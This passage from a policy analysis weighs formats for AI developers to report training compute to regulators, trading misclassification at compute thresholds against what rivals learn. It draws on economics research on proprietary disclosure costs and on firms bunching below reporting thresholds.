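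### When the threshold moves

Legislators may also change the rule, for example by raising the threshold to 3×10²⁵ FLOP, and the official may then have to apply the new threshold to reports that developers have already filed.

| What the developer reported | Wrong at 10²⁵ | Wrong at 3×10²⁵ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no at 10²⁵ | 0% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| Power-of-ten band | 0% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
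| Nearest power of ten | 16.7% | 0.8% | 8.7% |
| One significant figure | 0.7% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Two significant figures | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The band from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ now contains models on both sides of the threshold. The official makes the fewest mistakes by treating them all as above it, but she still misclassifies every model between 10²⁵ and 3×10²⁵, or about 16 percent of the total. The old yes-or-no question fails in the same way. Rounding to the nearest power of ten goes from worst to second best, only because its cutoff of 3.2×10²⁵ happens to be close to the new threshold. A format that fits one rule perfectly can therefore fail badly under another. Rounding to one significant figure works tolerably at both thresholds, though never perfectly.

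The regulator could avoid the problem by also asking developers whether their compute exceeds 3×10²⁵. The two answers would let the official apply either threshold without error, while still leaving the rival a 15-fold range on average. That is better on both counts than power-of-ten bands, so a right to ask follow-up questions may be more useful than an extra digit. But asking takes time, some developers may have shut down or lost their records, and researchers who rely on published reports usually can't demand new answers.

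### The break-even weight

Suppose the regulator can't ask again and thinks the old and new thresholds are equally likely to apply. The official's average error is then the last column of the table. The yes-or-no answer dominates both the power-of-ten bands and rounding to the nearest power of ten, which leaves a choice between yes or no, one significant figure and two. Each of these is better on one measure and worse on the other, so the regulator now needs a weight:

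total cost = wrong decisions + w × narrowing

Wrong decisions are counted per hundred models. The rival's range starts out spanning three factors of ten, and narrowing is the number of those factors that the report removes. The weight w is the number of extra wrong decisions, per hundred models, that the regulator would accept to keep the rival's range ten times wider.

On average, a yes-or-no answer removes 1.33 factors of ten and one significant figure removes 2.86. The break-even weight, at which the two formats cost the same, is the difference in errors divided by the difference in narrowing:

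w = (8.0 − 1.5) / (2.86 − 1.33) ≈ 4.2

The regulator should ask for a yes-or-no answer if it would accept more than about four extra wrong decisions per hundred models to keep the rival's range ten times wider, and for the digit if it would accept fewer. It only needs to know whether w is above or below 4.2.

The European Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 percent. Allowing for that error, a second significant figure prevents only 0.3 more wrong decisions per hundred models, and one significant figure is better than either two figures or a yes-or-no answer when w is between about 2.4 and 4.4. If the estimates were exact, the second figure would prevent 1.3 more wrong decisions per hundred while narrowing a range that is already small, and one figure would not be the best of the three formats at any weight.

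The procedure can rank only the formats on its list. The earlier proposal to divide each factor of ten into five bands would misclassify no models at 10²⁵ and 2.6 percent at 3×10²⁵, again assuming exact figures. The rival could narrow the true figure only to a 1.6-fold range. On average, this format misclassifies slightly fewer models than rounding to one significant figure, and it reveals less to the rival.

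Tiered disclosure changes the weighing much more than any of these refinements. Suppose the public sees only yes or no, while the official also sees the compute figure to one significant digit, which has a 10 percent chance of leaking. The expected extra narrowing is then a tenth of what publishing the digit would cause, so the break-even weight rises tenfold, to about 42. Few regulators would accept 42 wrong decisions per hundred models to protect a compute figure, so they should collect the digit.

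### What disclosure costs firms

How much weight leaked information deserves depends on how much a developer loses when its rivals learn more. For AI this is largely unknown, and Wan and colleagues still list the costs of transparency among the field's open questions. Economists have studied this loss in other industries and call it a proprietary cost.

The standard theory comes from a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, which *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) sets out step by step. A manager who wants the highest share price knows something about the firm's value that investors don't, and can either publish it truthfully or stay silent. If publishing costs nothing, nearly all managers end up publishing. Investors value each silent firm at the average for all silent firms, so managers of the better ones publish. This lowers the average for the firms still silent,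 which leads the next best to publish too, and so on.

A proprietary cost stops this process partway. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and publishing costs a firm 10. A firm worth 20 ends up with 10 if it publishes. If it stays silent, it also gets 10, the average value of the silent firms, which are worth between 0 and 20. Firms worth more than 20 therefore publish, and the rest don't. If publishing costs 30, the cut-off rises to 60.

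When publishing is costly, a firm's silence is ambiguous, because the firm may be withholding bad news or good news that wasn't worth that cost. An overseer has the same problem when a developer withholds a test result. Mandatory disclosure removes the ambiguity but makes every firm bear the cost. The theory doesn't predict how large that cost is.

Contracts filed with the US securities regulator, the SEC, offer some evidence. Public companies must file their important contracts, but may black out details such as prices, specifications and deadlines to protect themselves from competitors. *Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found that redaction is associated with higher dealer charges, which protect dealers against better-informed traders, and with fewer shares changing hands. Firms redact more often in competitive industries, and less often when they are about to borrow long-term.

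*Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) covers 2,199 firms that went public between 1996 and 2011. About 40 percent redacted at least one contract. On the first day of trading, their shares rose by about seven percentage points more than those of firms that redacted nothing. The average rise for all firms was about 21 percent. A first-day rise means the firm sold its shares too cheaply, so in a $100 million offering a redacting firm gave up roughly another $7 million. Presumably these firms expected to lose more than that if competitors read the contracts. Over the next three years they had higher profits and faster sales growth than others in their industries, though firms with valuable secrets might have done better even without redacting.

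Investors can also take a redaction as good news. *The Paradox of Innovation Nondisclosure* (Kankanhalli, Kwan and Merkley, 2024) examines licences for patents and other intellectual property and finds that markets reacted positively when firms redacted details of the technology, apparently because investors assumed that firms hide only valuable technology.

In the years Boone studied, firms had to apply to the SEC to redact a contract, and the SEC could refuse. Since 2019, they have been able to file redacted contracts without applying (Arnold & Porter, 2019). California's SB 53 likewise lets developers decide for themselves what to redact, so a redaction by an AI developer is weaker evidence of a real proprietary cost than one in Boone's sample.

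Evidence on compulsory disclosure comes from Europe, where limited-liability companies above a certain size must publish full financial statements. The size threshold varies by country, and Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019) used these differences in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* to compare industries in up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018. For each industry, they calculated what share of firms would have to report under each country's thresholds if every country had the same mix of firm sizes. This kept differences in countries' growth or industrial policy from distorting the comparison.

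When the rule covered another 10 percentage points of an industry's firms, the share of firms that innovated fell by 1.8 points, or 5 percent of its average level. The average firm's spending on innovation fell by 16 percent. The industry's total spending didn't fall, because a few large firms spent more while many small ones cut back or stopped. Firms also gained from reading each other's reports, and without that benefit the share that innovated would have fallen by 2.3 points instead of 1.8.

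Germany began enforcing its reporting rule in 2007. Innovation then fell most in local markets with only a few firms. Breuer and colleagues suggest that these firms had been keeping a profitable niche secret and had few neighbours whose reports could help them in return.

These numbers don't apply well to the leading AI developers. The largest European firms always had to report, so the study can't show how a new reporting duty affects the biggest companies. The firms also published profits and business risks rather than the quantities that went into a product. None of this research compares an exact figure with a range, the choice an AI regulator faces. People who worry about the pace of AI development might not consider slower innovation a harm.

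The pattern may carry over better than the percentages. If a rule applies to all leading developers, each one sees its rivals' figures, which should offset part of what it loses by disclosing its own. A small company with one unusual method could reveal that method and learn little of use from the others. That is a reason to let small developers report in less detail, as the EU's summary of training content already does for scraped domains.

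### Harms without a common unit

Any choice of w may look arbitrary because it weighs a possible catastrophe against a trade secret. Checking for dominance avoids this problem because it doesn't require comparing the two. In the compute example, this check eliminated two of the five formats even after the threshold became uncertain.

A cautious official can also convert much of the lost oversight into a monetary cost by treating every doubtful model as above the threshold. She then misses no large models but inspects some smaller ones needlessly. At a threshold of 3×10²⁵ FLOP, power-of-ten bands cause about 16 needless inspections per hundred models, and one significant figure causes about 2.6. If an inspection costs $500,000, the bands cost $6.6 million more per hundred models, or about $66,000 per model reported. That expense is worthwhile only if an average developer would lose more than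 $66,000 if its rivals learned the first digit. A leading developer plausibly would. If the figure helped a rival save 1 percent of a $100 million training run, the rival would gain $1 million.

The calculation assumes that the regulator has enough inspectors. In the earlier example, the team could examine only 12 of 30 models, so each needless inspection would displace one that might have mattered. The official would again have to weigh missed dangers against leaked secrets.

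### Guessed probabilities

The even spread of models and the even odds of a new threshold are both assumptions, and a regulator can check whether its choice depends on them. If the chance that the threshold will move to 3×10²⁵ is below about 5 percent, a yes-or-no answer is the better choice, because it causes fewer errors than one significant figure and also reveals less. If the chance is higher, the choice depends on how much weight the regulator gives to lost oversight relative to leaked information.

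| Weight w | Chance of a new threshold above which one significant figure is better than yes or no |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 8 | 90% |

A regulator that thinks the odds of a change are about even and that w is between 1 and 4 can ask for the digit without refining either estimate. If it puts w at 8, it needs to be almost certain of a change before asking for the digit. Abowd and Schmutte similarly vary the weight for several US statistical programmes, including the counts used to draw voting districts and the tax data used to model policy.

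The error rate also depends on how much compute developers use to train their models. If they trained most models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, few would fall in the band that straddles the new threshold, and power-of-ten bands would produce an error rate far below 16 percent. A yes-or-no question at the right threshold produces no errors regardless of how training compute is distributed.

### Models that stop just below an edge

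Firms may change what they do to stay below a disclosure threshold. In *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018) found that firms in 12 European countries bunched just below reporting thresholds from 2003 to 2011. If firms had ignored the thresholds, about as many would have been slightly above them as slightly below. At least 8 percent of the firms that would have been just above a threshold for publishing an income statement shrank to avoid it.

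These firms gave up about 6.5 percent of their assets on average. If a firm did this by selling its unpaid invoices at a discount to repay debt, it would lose about 8 percent of its earnings. When a country moved its threshold, the bunching moved too, so the threshold almost certainly caused it. *The Costs of Firm Growth* (Miglino and Roma) uses the same kind of evidence to estimate what size thresholds cost Italian firms.

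Only some edges have this effect. Bernard and colleagues found no such bunching where firms only had to add other items, such as a cash flow statement. The bunching was also concentrated in the years after the statements went online, where competitors could easily find them. AI developers are therefore most likely to bunch below edges that trigger expensive duties, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU, and have less reason to change their plans when an edge only determines which box they tick.

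A developer that really stops at 9.8×10²⁴ FLOP belongs in the lower band, so its report is correct. The rule may still miss a dangerous model, but a more exact report wouldn't change that. The format becomes a problem when a developer exceeds the lower band's limit and uses the permitted 30 percent error to report the lower band anyway.

Auditors can concentrate on estimates between 7.7×10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, where that error could mean the true figure is above the threshold. In the illustration, only about 4 percent of models fall in this range, so checking them all would take little work. But with power-of-ten bands, an auditor can't tell which models these are and would have to check the whole band, which holds a third of all models. The regulator could solve this with one confidential question about whether the estimate is within the permitted error of the next band edge.

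If a regulator has exact figures for many models, it can also look for bunching directly. With 300 models in the illustration, about five should fall within 10 percent below the edge and about five within a similar distance above it. If ten were just below and one just above, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided only about six times in a thousand. Even so, the cause might be innocent. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) offers the hypothesis that rules written for computers to check can make more firms appear to cluster at a legal line because regulators measure them more precisely, not only because firms have changed their behaviour. With only 30 models, the regulator would expect fewer than one on each side and would have to examine each model near the edge individually.
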